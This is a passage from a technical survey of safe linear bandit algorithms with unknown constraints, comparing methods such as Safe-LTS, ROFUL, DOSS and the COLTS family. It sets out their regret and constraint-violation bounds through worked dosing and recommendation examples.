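The algorithm plays the action that looks best on the current estimates only if a lower confidence bound on its reward is above the floor. To explore, it takes the action with the highest guaranteed reward and mixes in as much of a random action as the floor allows. It explores often enough for V_t to grow at a set rate in every direction. Its expected regret is at most of order √T·log T.

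A floor in every round slows exploration much more than a floor on the total. Under a floor on the total, the clinic whose standard treatment has a mean benefit of 0.5 could give every tenth patient a full dose of an untried treatment. If the floor is 0.45 for each patient, the clinic can replace at most a tenth of each standard dose with the new treatment. Information grows with the square of the dose, so ten of these patients add 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the new treatment's entry in V_t, while one full dose adds 1.

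In another respect, a reward floor is an easy constraint. The highest-reward action in X always has a reward above the floor, so x* has a positive margin. This helps explain why Khezeli and Bitar can reach a √T rate with forced exploration, while Safe-LUCB in general cannot.

### Compensating for the missing optimum

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) has no exploration phase. As in a standard safe linear bandit, the constraint has its own unknown vector and the learner sees noisy readings of the constraint. There is one constraint, with a positive limit α. The action set X is convex and contains the zero action, which is therefore safe with margin α.

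In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a random parameter near its estimate and acts as though it were the truth. In each round, their algorithm, Safe-LTS, does the following:

1. Draw a random vector η_t and set θ̃_t = θ̂_t + ω_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t. The matrix V_t^(−1/2) makes the noise large in directions that the learner has seldom tried.
2. Compute P_t from the constraint readings.
3. Play the x in P_t that maximises θ̃_t·x.

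Ordinary Thompson sampling works because the chosen action's reward under the draw is often at least the true reward of x*. For Safe-LTS, Moradipari and colleagues have to prove the same thing without having x* in P_t. They use a scaled-down copy, x*/(1 + ρ_t(x*)/α), which is always in P_t, so the chosen action's reward under the draw is at least the copy's. The copy's reward under the draw reaches the true reward of x* if the draw overestimates the reward of x* by an extra ρ_t(x*)/α or so.

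The required overestimate and the random noise at x* are both proportional to the noise scale at x*, so the scale cancels, and enlarging the noise by a fixed factor of 1 + 2/α (9 in the running example) is enough. The proof doesn't need a lower bound on how well the learner has measured every direction. Safe-LUCB used its exploration phase to get such a bound.

Regret is of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithmic factors, the same as for Thompson sampling without constraints, but with an extra factor of about 1/α. In four-dimensional simulations of 10,000 rounds, averaged over 20 random problems, regret grew at about the same rate as for a version that knew the true feasible set. Steadily reducing the noise during the run lowered regret, but Moradipari and colleagues have no proof for that variant.

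Pacchiano and colleagues, extending work they published in 2021, get the same effect without randomness. They add a larger bonus to the reward:

1. Compute P_t.
2. Play the x in P_t that maximises θ̂_t·x + κ·½ρ_t(x), with κ larger than 1.

An ordinary optimistic learner has κ = 1. To find the right value, let M be the margin of the known safe action x_s and let Δ_s = θ·(x* − x_s) be its reward gap. Consider the mixture σx* + (1 − σ)x_s. The worst plausible reading of constraint i is at most α_i + ρ_t(x*) at x*, and it is at most α_i − M at x_s if the learner knows the cost of that action. The mixture is therefore in P_t when

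σ = M / (M + ρ_t(x*)).

The mixture's reward is lower than x*'s by (1 − σ)Δ_s, which equals σρ_t(x*)·Δ_s/M. All the uncertainty about the mixture's constraint readings comes from its share of x*, so a bonus with κ = 1 + 2Δ_s/M covers the loss. The chosen action's estimated reward plus bonus is then at least the true reward of x*, and the regret in round t is at most (1 + Δ_s/M)·ρ_t(x_t). Summing over rounds gives regret of order (1 + Δ_s/M)·d√T. The learner doesn't know Δ_s, but if no reward exceeds 1, it can use 1 minus the reward of x_s instead. With several constraints, M is the slack on the tightest one.

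In the two-compound example, the clinic knows both rewards, so an ordinary bonus would serve no purpose. The larger bonus encourages exploration to learn about the constraint. The untried compound has a much larger noise scale, so the learner gives small doses of that compound until it has a good estimate of its side effect.

The argument requires every mixture of x* and x_s to be an available action, so Pacchiano and colleagues assume that X is star-convex around x_s, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from x_s to each of its points. Every convex set has this property, and so does a choice among K drugs, each of which can be given at any dose from zero upwards. A choice among K separate options lacks it. Playing the safe option then gives no information about the others, and trying any of them might break the constraint, so a learner that must never break it can only keep playing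 the safe option. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the constraint to hold only on average over a random choice of option.

If the learner doesn't know the reward and cost of x_s, it can first estimate them by playing x_s repeatedly. This takes more rounds when the margin is smaller.

The bonus method had lower regret than Safe-LTS in two sets of simulations, including one with ten dimensions and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each comparison averaged only ten runs and used action sets made of finitely many rays. The method is easy to compute on these sets because it only has to check the two ends of the safe part of each ray. Maximising the optimistic reward over a general convex set can be intractable.

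### Choosing a direction, then a distance

The factor κ has to be fixed in advance, from worst-case bounds. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid this by separating two decisions. If the zero action is safe and x* has positive reward, the best action in any promising direction is the longest feasible one. The learner only has to find the right direction and then go as far as it safely can. Their algorithm, ROFUL, does this in two steps:

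1. Find the action x̃_t with the highest optimistic reward among all actions that might be feasible, using the optimistic test on the constraint.
2. Shrink x̃_t towards zero until it is in P_t, and play the result.

The set in step 1 contains x*, so the usual optimistic argument applies to x̃_t. Shrinking x̃_t loses little reward when the learner knows its direction well. The scaling factor is at least α/(α + ρ_t(x̃_t)), so the loss is at most of order ρ_t(x_t)/α.

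Summed over rounds, this gives regret of order d√T/α. A reward bonus gives the same order with different constants, because ROFUL's bound depends on the actual length of θ, while the bonus depends on the assumed maximum length. Hutchinson and colleagues simulated both methods on 30 random problems with limits between 0.25 and 1, and on another 30 with limits between 0.05 and 0.25. ROFUL did better on average with the looser limits. With the tighter limits, the averages were similar, and the bonus method varied less between problems.

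Moradipari and colleagues had earlier simulated an optimistic learner with its confidence set enlarged by 1 + 2/α. It beat Safe-LTS on many problems, but on another its regret did not appear to grow like √T. Hutchinson and colleagues prove a √T regret bound for an enlargement of this size, so the poor result probably reflects the length of the run or the approximation that Moradipari and colleagues used to make the optimistic method computable.

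Thinking in directions leads to better bounds for some shapes of problem. Suppose every feasible action outside the best direction has a reward at least Δ below that of x*. ROFUL then picks a wrong direction at most about d²·log²T/(α²Δ²) times. A learner that knows Δ can wait until one direction has clearly won and then treat the problem as one-dimensional. Its regret is of order

d²/(α²Δ) + √T/α

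up to logarithmic factors, so the number of dimensions no longer multiplies √T. The √T term remains because, unlike with a known polytope, the learner still has to find out how far it can go. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the bonus method can gain from a clear best direction in a similar way.

If X consists of K rays from zero, another of their algorithms eliminates poor directions in phases of doubling length. Its regret is of order √(dT)/α² and depends on K only through logarithms, which improves on d√T when K is much smaller than 2^d. In a simulation with ten directions, ROFUL had lower regret despite its weaker bound.

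The step from an optimistic proposal to a safe action also works outside linear bandits. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, let an adversary choose the losses and allow general constraint functions. One algorithm proposes actions from the optimistic set, and a mapping turns each proposal into an action from the pessimistic set. They define a quantity that measures how much reward this mapping gives up beyond what the information gained can justify. If the average of this quantity stays large as T grows, no safe algorithm can bring average regret to zero. For linear constraints, scaling makes the quantity small enough for √T regret, where the best earlier bound they knew of was T^(2/3).

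### Sampling the constraints as well

The remaining difficulty is computation. Safe-LTS solves one optimisation problem per round, but each of the m constraints in P_t contains the term ½ρ_t(x), which makes it a cone constraint instead of a linear one. Gangrade and Saligrama report that cone constraints often slow a solver by a factor of ten. Optimistic methods need even more computation, because choosing their action is NP-hard in general and the practical approximations solve 2d such problems per round.

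Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm, S-COLTS (scaling constrained linear Thompson sampling), replaces the cone constraints with linear ones. It draws random constraints as well as a random reward, solves the resulting program, and then scales the solution back to safety. The idea of scaling comes from Hutchinson and colleagues. The algorithm has four parts:

1. Estimate the margin of x_s. Play x_s repeatedly and compute upper and lower confidence bounds on its slack for each constraint. Stop when every lower bound is at least half the corresponding upper bound. The smallest lower bound, M₀, is then between M(x_s)/2 and M(x_s).
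2. Keep the estimate of x_s accurate. In any later round in which the possible sampling error at x_s exceeds M₀/3, play x_s again.
3. Otherwise, draw a random reward vector θ̃_t and constraint matrix Ã_t. Find the x in X that maximises θ̃_t·x subject to Ã_t x ≤ α, and call it b_t.
4. Play σb_t + (1 − σ)x_s, with σ between 0 and 1 as large as possible while the mixture stays in P_t.

The first part takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/M(x_s)². For one constraint, a margin of 1/4 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 rounds. If x_s is the zero action, the learner already knows its margin and can skip this part. The second part ensures that x_s satisfies the sampled constraints, because otherwise the program in the third part might have no feasible action.

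In the running example, suppose again that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the draw gives 0.4. The sampled program maximises x subject to 0.4x ≤ 0.25, and its solution is 0.625. If a were 0.6, this action would produce a reading of 0.375, which is 1.5 times the limit. The learner therefore scales the action by 2/3 and plays 0.417. A draw of 0.6 would give 0.417 without scaling. Finding σ is a one-dimensional search even when d is large.

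The sampled program has to be generous often enough. It should leave x* feasible and make its reward look at least as high as it is. Drawing separate noise for the reward and for each constraint makes this unlikely when there are many constraints, because each draw is another chance to exclude x*. Gangrade and Saligrama use a single random vector ζ for all of them:

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + ω_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ, and each row of Ã_t is the corresponding row of Â_t minus ω_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ.

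With coupled noise, a draw that raises the apparent reward of x* by some amount lowers its apparent use of every constraint by the same amount. The reward and constraint estimates all have the same error bound at x*, ½ρ_t(x*). A draw that raises the apparent reward of x* by at least this bound therefore makes up for the estimation error in the reward and in all m constraints at once.

With ζ uniform on a sphere of radius √(3d), this happens with probability at least 0.28, however many constraints there are. If one reward and nine constraints each had a separate draw, all ten would pass the same test with probability about 3 in a million. An action can be useful without passing the test, so this figure overstates the problem with separate draws. In Gangrade and Saligrama's simulations with separate noise, the share of rounds with useful proposals fell as the number of constraints grew, but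 more slowly than the probability of every draw passing.

The regret proof calls a proposal useful if its reward gap is no larger than its possible sampling error. Such a proposal is either nearly optimal or informative. For a round with any other proposal, the proof looks back to the last useful one and compares the two. The sampled constraints change in every round, so the old proposal may no longer satisfy them, and the proof shrinks it towards x_s until it does. Since useful proposals are frequent, the learner never has to look back far on average. With high probability no round breaks a constraint, and regret is of order

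(1 + Δ_s/M(x_s))·d^(3/2)√T + d²·Δ_s/M(x_s)²

up to logarithmic factors. The second term pays for the rounds spent on x_s itself. Compared with the bonus method, the first term has an extra factor of √d, which comes from the radius of the sphere. All known efficient algorithms for linear bandits have this factor, with or without unknown constraints.

Safety depends only on the scaling step, so the learner can draw ζ in any way without affecting safety. The learner can therefore use much less noise than the regret proof requires, which usually lowers regret in practice.

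The problem is harder when the situation changes from round to round. Pacchiano and colleagues assume a single action that is safe for every patient or customer who might arrive. Gangrade and Saligrama consider this unrealistic and think it more natural to assume a safe policy, which gives a safe action for each situation, as a doctor's usual practice does. But the margin then varies with the situation, and the learner may have no way to estimate it for a kind of patient it has never seen. Without the margin, the learner can't tell how far to scale back. Gangrade and Saligrama leave the general case open.

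One experiment compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS on a problem with nine dimensions and nine unknown constraints, running each method 100 times for 50,000 rounds. Both used noise of radius 0.5, although the proof would require about 5.2. Neither method broke a constraint in any run, even with δ set to 0.1, which suggests that the confidence sets are wider than they need to be. S-COLTS had slightly lower median regret and was about 5.2 times faster per round. Its runs took 18.7 minutes in total on a laptop, against 96.7 minutes for Safe-LTS. The known safe action x_s was set to zero so that the learner could skip playing it repeatedly, so the comparison leaves out the rounds needed to estimate a margin.

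## The case for small violations in each round, with no known safe action

Hard enforcement needs an action that the learner knows to be safe before round 1, and in some problems nobody knows one. In a drug trial, for example, compound 1 might have a side effect that compound 2 relieves, so every dose of the first needs a proportional dose of the second. Gangrade and colleagues point out that the constraint then has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0, which the zero dose meets with equality. A pessimistic learner can't start with the zero dose because it has no safety margin. Compound 2 alone would have a margin on this constraint, but it might break another. In crowd work, finding a safe division of tasks requires knowing how good the workers are, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

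Soft enforcement does not need a known safe action. The argument for it is that a small violation often does little harm. If a treatment may cause headaches in at most 10% of patients and some mixture causes them in 11%, then on average one more patient in every hundred gets a headache than the limit allows. The limits may also be estimates, and there is little point in enforcing a limit more precisely than it is known. For example, engineers usually have to find the minimum safe quality of a component by experiment, because manufacturing and measurement both vary.

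This reasoning doesn't apply when harm jumps at the limit, as when a slight overload trips a power grid. It also applies only to the size of violations, not their number, and the methods below may exceed a limit slightly in almost every round.

### Choosing among actions that might be safe

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, studied the simplest case, a choice among K separate options such as fixed doses of a drug. Each option has an unknown mean reward and an unknown mean risk, and the limit on risk is α. Their learner repeats three steps:

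1. For each option, compute an upper confidence bound on its reward and a lower confidence bound on its risk.
2. Keep every option whose lower bound on risk is at most α.
3. Among these, play the option with the highest upper bound on reward.

The method is "doubly optimistic" because it judges each option by the highest reward and lowest risk that are plausible given the data. If an option's risk exceeds the limit α by Δ, the lower bound on its risk rises above α after about log T/Δ² plays, and the learner drops it. A safe option whose reward is Δ below that of the best safe option also gets about log T/Δ² plays. If an option is both unsafe and less rewarding, the larger gap determines how soon the learner stops playing it. Chen and colleagues count the larger gap as the loss from each play, so each option adds about log T/Δ to the total loss, where Δ is its larger gap. For yes-or-no outcomes,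 they prove that no algorithm that does well on every problem can improve on this by more than a factor of about two.

They simulated the method with results from a real trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug, using infections as the risk:

| Dose (mg) | 0 | 25 | 75 | 150 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.537 |
| Infection rate | 0.160 | 0.259 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.293 |

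With a limit of 0.21, the best safe dose is 75 mg, and 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. Over 500 runs of about 50,000 rounds, both the regret and the number of unsafe plays stayed well below the theoretical bounds. But counting violations can mislead. With a limit of 0.20, the 150 mg dose would be unsafe by only 0.009, and Chen and colleagues would expect the learner to need about 100,000 rounds before it gave that dose less than a third of the time. A count of unsafe rounds would treat each 150 mg dose as seriously as a 300 mg dose.

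### The optimistic set

Gangrade and colleagues extended double optimism to linear bandits with an algorithm called DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection). It keeps every action that would be safe under at least one constraint matrix in the confidence set:

O_t = {x in X : (Â_t x)_i − ½ρ_t(x) ≤ α_i for every i}.

Each row of A has its own confidence set, so an action that passes all m tests is feasible under a single plausible matrix Ã. DOSS then picks the action x_t in O_t and the plausible reward vector θ̃_t that maximize θ̃_t·x_t. Agrawal and Devanur solved the same program for limits on totals. The analysis of DOSS is new in that it bounds E_T and S_T, which do not allow offsetting between rounds.

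In the running example with a between 0.4 and 0.6, the optimistic set contains every action up to 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and DOSS plays the largest, as Agrawal and Devanur's learner does. If the noise has standard deviation 1, δ is 0.05 and the estimate of a stays at its true value of 1/2, the formula for ω_t gives roughly these figures:

| Round | Plausible values of a | Action | S_T so far |
|---|---|---|---|
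| 310 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 | 78 |
| 550 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.833 | 125 |
| 4,200 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.625 | 450 |
| 26,500 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.556 | 1,300 |

Every action is above 1/2, so E_T stays at zero. The learner exceeds the limit in every round, but by less and less. It also learns quickly, because larger actions give more information about a. The pessimistic learner needed about 16,000 rounds to narrow a down to between 0.4 and 0.6.

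The basic guarantee rests on the same two inequalities as Agrawal and Devanur's bound. Suppose the confidence sets contain the true parameters. Then x* is in O_t, so θ̃_t·x_t is at least θ·x*, and some plausible matrix makes x_t feasible. The reward lost in round t and the worst excess in round t are therefore both at most ρ_t(x_t). The noise scale is never negative, so these bounds still hold when negative amounts count as zero. Summing over rounds gives

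E_T and S_T of order d√T,

up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a feasible action to exist, but it doesn't require slack, and X can have any shape.

The same inequality bounds other measures of harm. If harm grows with the square of the excess, total harm is at most the sum of ρ_t(x_t)², which is only about d² log² T. If harm grows with a power h below 2, the bound grows like T^(1 − h/2). As h approaches zero, the measure becomes a count of violations and the bound approaches T, so it no longer guarantees anything. The strength of the case for soft enforcement therefore depends on how harm grows just above the limit.

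### Why lost reward can grow only logarithmically

The log² T regret bound for a known polytope relies on a fixed set of corners, but when A is unknown, the estimated corners move in every round. In d dimensions, a corner is a point that meets d independent constraints with equality. Gangrade and colleagues track these constraints, which still define the same corner when its estimated position changes.

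If X is a polytope, DOSS always plays a corner of this kind. Its optimistic set is a union of polytopes, one for each plausible matrix. The chosen action has the highest plausible reward in the union, so it is also the best action in its own polytope and must be a corner of it. In every round, x_t therefore meets some set of d constraints with equality for some plausible matrix, and these can include the known constraints that define X. The remaining question is how often DOSS uses the wrong set.

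Their example has two variables and one unknown constraint, and ignores the usual length limits to keep the numbers simple. The problem is to maximise x₁ + 2x₂ subject to

x₂ ≤ 1/2 (unknown), x₂ ≤ x₁, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0 (all known).

The optimum is (1, 1/2), with a reward of 2. The four constraints form six pairs:

| Pair met with equality | Corner | What is wrong with it | Noise scale needed to play it |
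|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ = 1 | (1, 1/2) | nothing, it is the optimum | none |
| x₂ = 1/2 and x₂ = x₁ | (1/2, 1/2) | reward is only 1.5 | 1/8 |
| x₂ = x₁ and x₁ = 1 | (1, 1) | breaks the limit by 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ = 1/2 and x₂ = 0 | none | the lines are parallel | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 | (1, 0) | reward is only 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = 0 | (0, 0) | reward is 0 | 2 |

The corner at (1, 1) shows how a safety gap works. DOSS never exceeds a limit by more than its noise scale ρ, so it can play this corner only while ρ is at least 1/2.

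For the corner at (1/2, 1/2), the learner knows the constraint x₂ = x₁ exactly but may misjudge the other by up to ρ. It therefore plays a point x_t on the line x₂ = x₁ with x₂ at most 1/2 + ρ. Along this line, the reward rises by 3 for each unit of x₂, so the true reward of x_t is at most 1.5 + 3ρ. By the optimism argument, it is also at least 2 − ρ. Hence 1.5 + 3ρ ≥ 2 − ρ, which requires ρ ≥ 1/8.

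The general definition follows the same steps. For a set I of d constraints, let ζ be the smallest error in the unknown constraints that allows any point to meet all of I with equality without breaking the other constraints. Let γ be the difference between the optimal reward and the best reward available at error ζ, and let s bound how fast that best reward can rise as the error grows further. Playing I then requires

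ρ ≥ ζ and ρ ≥ (γ + sζ)/(1 + s).

The gap of I is the larger of these two lower bounds. For the corner at (1/2, 1/2), ζ = 0, γ = 1/2 and s = 3, which gives 1/8 again. Gangrade and colleagues show that every wrong set has a positive gap, using the theory of how a linear program's value changes when its constraints change.

Let G be the smallest gap of any wrong set, which is 1/8 in the example. Whenever DOSS uses a wrong set, the noise scale ρ_t(x_t) is at least G. The squared noise scales sum to about d² log² T, so DOSS uses a wrong set in at most about d² log² T/G² rounds. As with the gap Δ for a known polytope, the total reward lost in these rounds is about d² log² T/G.

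In the remaining rounds, DOSS uses only sets of constraints that x* meets with equality, and it loses no reward. In the example, it plays x₁ = 1 and sets x₂ to the highest plausible value of the unknown limit, which is at least 1/2, so the reward is at least 2. In general, the reward vector θ is a weighted combination of the d rows of A whose constraints determine x*. The extra reward at x_t is the same weighted combination of the amounts by which x_t exceeds those constraints. DOSS chooses the plausible parameters that make the reward look highest, which makes every term in the combination zero or positive.

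The last step needs a nondegeneracy condition. Any d constraints that x* meets with equality must be linearly independent, so that they determine x* completely. The noise in the constraint readings must also have zero probability of falling in any lower-dimensional subspace, which the learner can ensure by adding a tiny amount of continuous noise. The condition still allows more than d constraints to pass through x*, but in two dimensions, for example, it rules out two copies of the same constraint passing through x*. A solver would normally delete the duplicate, but a learner that doesn't know the constraints can't. Gangrade and colleagues believe the condition is needed only for their method of proof, but they haven't proved the result without it.

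With probability at least 1 − δ, DOSS then achieves

E_T of order d² log² T/G and S_T of order d√T,

where the second bound leaves out logarithmic factors. The √T growth has moved entirely into the violation, and a lower bound shows that E_T and S_T cannot both be logarithmic on every problem. The factor 1/G is also unavoidable in general. G can be tiny, since it is the smallest gap among all wrong sets of d constraints, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with d. The logarithmic bound is then useful only for very large T, but the basic d√T bound still holds.

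Gangrade and colleagues ran DOSS on the two-variable example 30 times for 10,000 rounds each, with a noise variance of 0.1. E_T averaged close to zero, although it reached about 100 in a few runs. Most runs used a wrong pair of constraints in fewer than 100 rounds. S_T ended at about 800, an average excess of 0.08 per round over a limit of 0.5. After about round 5,000, DOSS almost never exceeded the limit by more than 0.05, so the second half can account for only about 250 of the 800.

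### When violation is logarithmic too

A small tolerance ε removes the √T term. Suppose an excess counts only in rounds where it is larger than ε. In any such round the noise scale is also larger than ε, so the excess is at most ρ_t(x_t)²/ε. Summing gives a total violation of order

d² log² T/ε.

The number of rounds with an excess above ε is likewise at most about d² log² T/ε². DOSS never uses ε, so these bounds hold for every tolerance ε at once. A clinic with a limit of 10% and a regulator who tolerates 10.5% can apply different values of ε to the same run. The bound grows as ε shrinks, and cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.005 makes it a hundred times as large.

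Two other cases avoid the √T term even with zero tolerance, because the learner doesn't need to locate x* ever more precisely. One is a finite set of actions, where each action other than x* falls short in reward or exceeds a limit by at least a fixed amount Δ. Both E_T and S_T are then of order d² log² T/Δ. The other is a constraint matrix whose entries come from a finite list. In drug discovery, for example, an entry may be 1 if a compound binds to a receptor and 0 otherwise. If DOSS considers only matrices with entries from this list, the optimal corner has finitely many possible positions, and enough data rule out all the wrong ones. This result also needs the nondegeneracy condition.

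### Making double optimism computable

Choosing an action in DOSS is NP-hard, which is a serious practical problem. Even with known constraints, the learner has to maximise θ̂_t·x + ½ρ_t(x). The noise scale is convex, so this expression can have many local maxima, and improving an action step by step may end at one that is not the global maximum. When the constraints are unknown, the optimistic set that the learner searches may also be non-convex, because two actions may each be safe under a different plausible matrix while the point halfway between them is safe under none.

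For their simulation, Gangrade and colleagues replaced each ellipsoid of plausible vectors with a polytope that has 2d corners. The best choice then lies at a corner of every polytope, so the learner can check all combinations of corners by solving (2d)^(m+1) convex programs per round. Using polytopes weakens the bounds on E_T and S_T by factors of d and √d. The two-variable example needs 16 programs per round, but a problem with nine dimensions and nine unknown constraints would need about 3.6 trillion.

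Random sampling is an obvious alternative, since a single draw of the parameters gives an ordinary linear program when X is a polytope. In their simpler setting, Chen and colleagues got good results by drawing each option's reward at random from its plausible values given the data, but drawing risk the same way fails if the best option's risk is exactly α. However much data the learner has, the risk drawn for this option exceeds α in a fixed share of rounds, and the learner excludes the option in those rounds. In their simulations, regret grew in proportion to T. They fixed this by replacing the random draw with a low quantile of the plausible risks, so that the learner almost never excludes the best option. In the drug simulation, this version did better than the one based only on confidence bounds.

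Gangrade and Saligrama give two sampling methods for linear bandits with no known safe action. Both draw a random reward vector and constraint matrix using the coupled noise of S-COLTS. Neither method scales the solution back afterwards, because there is no known safe action to scale it towards. The learner plays the solution of the sampled program and accepts some violation.

#### E-COLTS: forced exploration

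S-COLTS also relied on the known safe action to make sure that the sampled program had a feasible action. E-COLTS (exploratory COLTS) relies on forced exploration for this. It first fixes a set of well-separated actions that cover all d directions. Each round then goes as follows:

1. If the number of exploration rounds so far is too low, play the next action in the fixed set. The required number is of order d^(3/2)√t by round t, up to logarithmic factors.
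2. Otherwise, draw a random reward vector and constraint matrix and solve the resulting program.
3. If the program has a feasible action, play its solution. If it has none, play the next action in the fixed set.

Exploration shrinks the noise scale at every action at least as fast as t^(−1/4), ignoring other factors. Once the noise scale at some action x is well below its margin M(x), x satisfies the sampled constraints with high probability and the program has a solution. This takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/M(x)⁴, so halving the margin multiplies the wait by 16. Slack also deals with the problem Chen and colleagues found. A draw may still exclude x*, but because X is convex, mixtures of x* and x include feasible actions close to x*.

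The method needs Slater's condition, but the learner doesn't need to know which action has slack. With high probability, S_T is of order d^(3/2)√T, and E_T is at most of order

(1 + θ·(x* − x)/M(x))·d^(3/2)√T + d³/M(x)⁴

for every x with a positive margin, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the shape of X. The most favourable x sets the bound, even if nobody could identify that action.

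With nine dimensions and 50,000 rounds, the formula can require more than 20,000 rounds of exploration. Gangrade and Saligrama expect, but have not proved, that in practice the learner needs to explore only when the sampled program has no feasible action, because an algorithm with low regret tends to try all directions anyway.

#### R-COLTS: repeated sampling

R-COLTS (resampling COLTS) requires only that a feasible action exists. In round t it makes about 4·log(t²/δ) independent draws, solves the program for each, and plays the solution with the highest sampled reward. If no draw gives a feasible program, it repeats its previous action.

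As in S-COLTS, each draw has a probability of at least 0.28 of leaving x* feasible and giving it a sampled reward at least as high as its true reward, θ·x*. With δ = 0.05, the learner makes about 90 draws in round 10,000, and the probability that all of them fail is negligible. When at least one succeeds, the highest sampled reward is at least θ·x*, which is all that the short proof for DOSS needed. The rest of that proof also applies here, with the same extra factor of √d as for S-COLTS, so E_T and S_T are both of order d^(3/2)√T. The bounds don't depend on any margin, so they hold even when every feasible action meets some constraint with equality.

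| Method | Assumption | Growth of E_T | Growth of S_T | Programs to solve in round t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | feasible action | d√T, or d² log² T/G on polytopes | d√T | NP-hard, or (2d)^(m+1) with weaker bounds |
| E-COLTS | Slater's condition | d^(3/2)√T, times a factor that depends on margins | d^(3/2)√T | at most 1 |
| R-COLTS | feasible action | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | about 4·log(t²/δ) |

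Gangrade and Saligrama tested the sampling methods on the nine-dimensional problem they had used for S-COLTS, again with 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. With one draw per round and no forced exploration, median E_T ended at about 600, far below d√(T log T), which is about 6,600 here. S_T was much larger, at roughly half that value. That is an average excess of about 0.07 per round on limits of 0.27, so violations were not small relative to the limits. One extra draw per round reduced E_T substantially and raised S_T slightly, and a second extra draw had less effect.

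These results are weak evidence of how the methods perform without a known safe action. The zero action was always feasible in this problem, even for the sampled constraints, so the learner never had to explore or resample to get a solution. The noise was again far smaller than the proofs require. The low regret suggests that the sampling methods may have a logarithmic bound on E_T like the one for DOSS, but Gangrade and Saligrama leave this question open.

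### When the situation changes from round to round

The right mixture may depend on a patient's age or history. Suppose a known function turns each combination of patient and mixture into a vector of d features, and that reward and side effects are linear in these features. Gangrade and Saligrama explain, without a full proof, that the R-COLTS bounds then still hold for any order of patients, because each draw is as likely as before to be optimistic about the best mixture for the current patient. E-COLTS is harder to adapt because its fixed set of exploratory actions may not cover all directions for every patient. It would need an exploration rule that covers them, and its regret bound also needs an action with slack for every patient who might arrive.

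In *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2026) study a case where double optimism is easy to compute. A film service recommends one provider's film to each visitor, and every provider must earn at least a set amount on average. Visitors fall into a finite number of types with known frequencies. The vector x lists the probability of recommending each provider to each type of visitor. In each round, the learner chooses x and the service measures each provider's expected earnings under x, averaged over visitor types. A shortfall in one round adds to the violation even if the provider earns more than its minimum in the next.

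The entries of x are probabilities, so none is negative. The most optimistic assumption is therefore that every unknown mean equals its upper confidence bound, and the learner solves only one linear program in each round. Ben Yahmed and colleagues call this method OLP (optimistic linear programming) and analyse it with gaps for sets of constraints, much as Gangrade and colleagues do for DOSS. Under a nondegeneracy condition, expected regret is of order log² T and expected violation is of order √T. If no provider's minimum is binding at the optimum, both are of order log² T. If the learner solves the program again only when the data for some visitor type and provider have doubled, the bounds stay the same up to constants and the number of programs solved over the whole run falls to order log T.

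A second method, OPLP, reverses the two growth rates. It is optimistic about total revenue but pessimistic about whether each provider reaches its minimum. Early on, there may be too little data for any x to pass the pessimistic test, and in those rounds the learner uses the OLP choice instead. If the signal level Γ is positive, the learner eventually has enough data for some x to pass. Expected violation is then of order log² T/Γ², and expected regret is of order √T. The method requires Slater's condition but no known safe action, though the learner breaks constraints while it is using the OLP choice.

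## Whether a safe round may make up for an unsafe one

In the running example, the learner maximises x between 0 and 1 subject to x/2 ≤ 1/4, and the best action is 1/2. Suppose it alternates between actions 0 and 1. Action 0 leaves slack of 1/4 and earns 1/2 less than the best action, while action 1 exceeds the limit by 1/4 and earns 1/2 more. After an even number of rounds T, these amounts cancel, so A_T and R_T are both zero. Nothing cancels in the roundwise measures, so S_T = T/8 and E_T = T/4. After 1,000 rounds, both totals are zero even though the learner has exceeded the limit 500 times, each time by as much as any action in X can.

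Gangrade and colleagues reject aggregate constraints for safety problems because giving one patient a placebo doesn't undo an unsafe dose given to another.

### How the two kinds of measure are related

With one constraint, every round either exceeds the limit or leaves some slack, so

A_T = S_T − (total slack in the rounds within the limit).

A small S_T therefore implies a small A_T, for any number of constraints. But a small A_T shows only that the slack in safe rounds has offset the excess in unsafe ones, as it does for the alternating learner, whose slack and excess each total T/8.

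The gap between the two measures depends on the problem and the algorithm. In the laboratory example, 37.5% of the scans are full scans, and each uses half an hour more than the average allowance. S_T is therefore 0.1875T, even though the laboratory never runs out of scanner time. The optimistic learner in the running example exceeds the limit in every round, so its A_T equals its S_T.

Offsetting in the reward is harder to do without breaking constraints. Suppose X is convex, and let λ be the extra reward that the learner could earn per unit of a slightly higher limit. In the running example, raising the limit by 0.01 raises the best action by 0.02, so λ = 2. No action can beat x* by more than λ times its own excess over the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, use this fact to bound roundwise regret. In the notation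 used here, their inequality is

E_T ≤ R_T + λ·S_T.

The bound holds with equality for the alternating learner, since T/4 = 0 + 2·T/8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Slater's condition holds, λ is at most 1/Γ. A learner with low ordinary regret and low roundwise violation then also has low roundwise regret, so the dispute is over whether a safe round may offset an unsafe one in the constraints.

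### What mixing can earn

Suppose X contains just two actions. One has reward 1 and risk 1, the other has reward 0 and risk 0, and the limit on risk is 1/2. The only feasible action earns nothing. A learner that plays each action in half of the rounds has an average risk of 1/2 and earns 1/2 per round.

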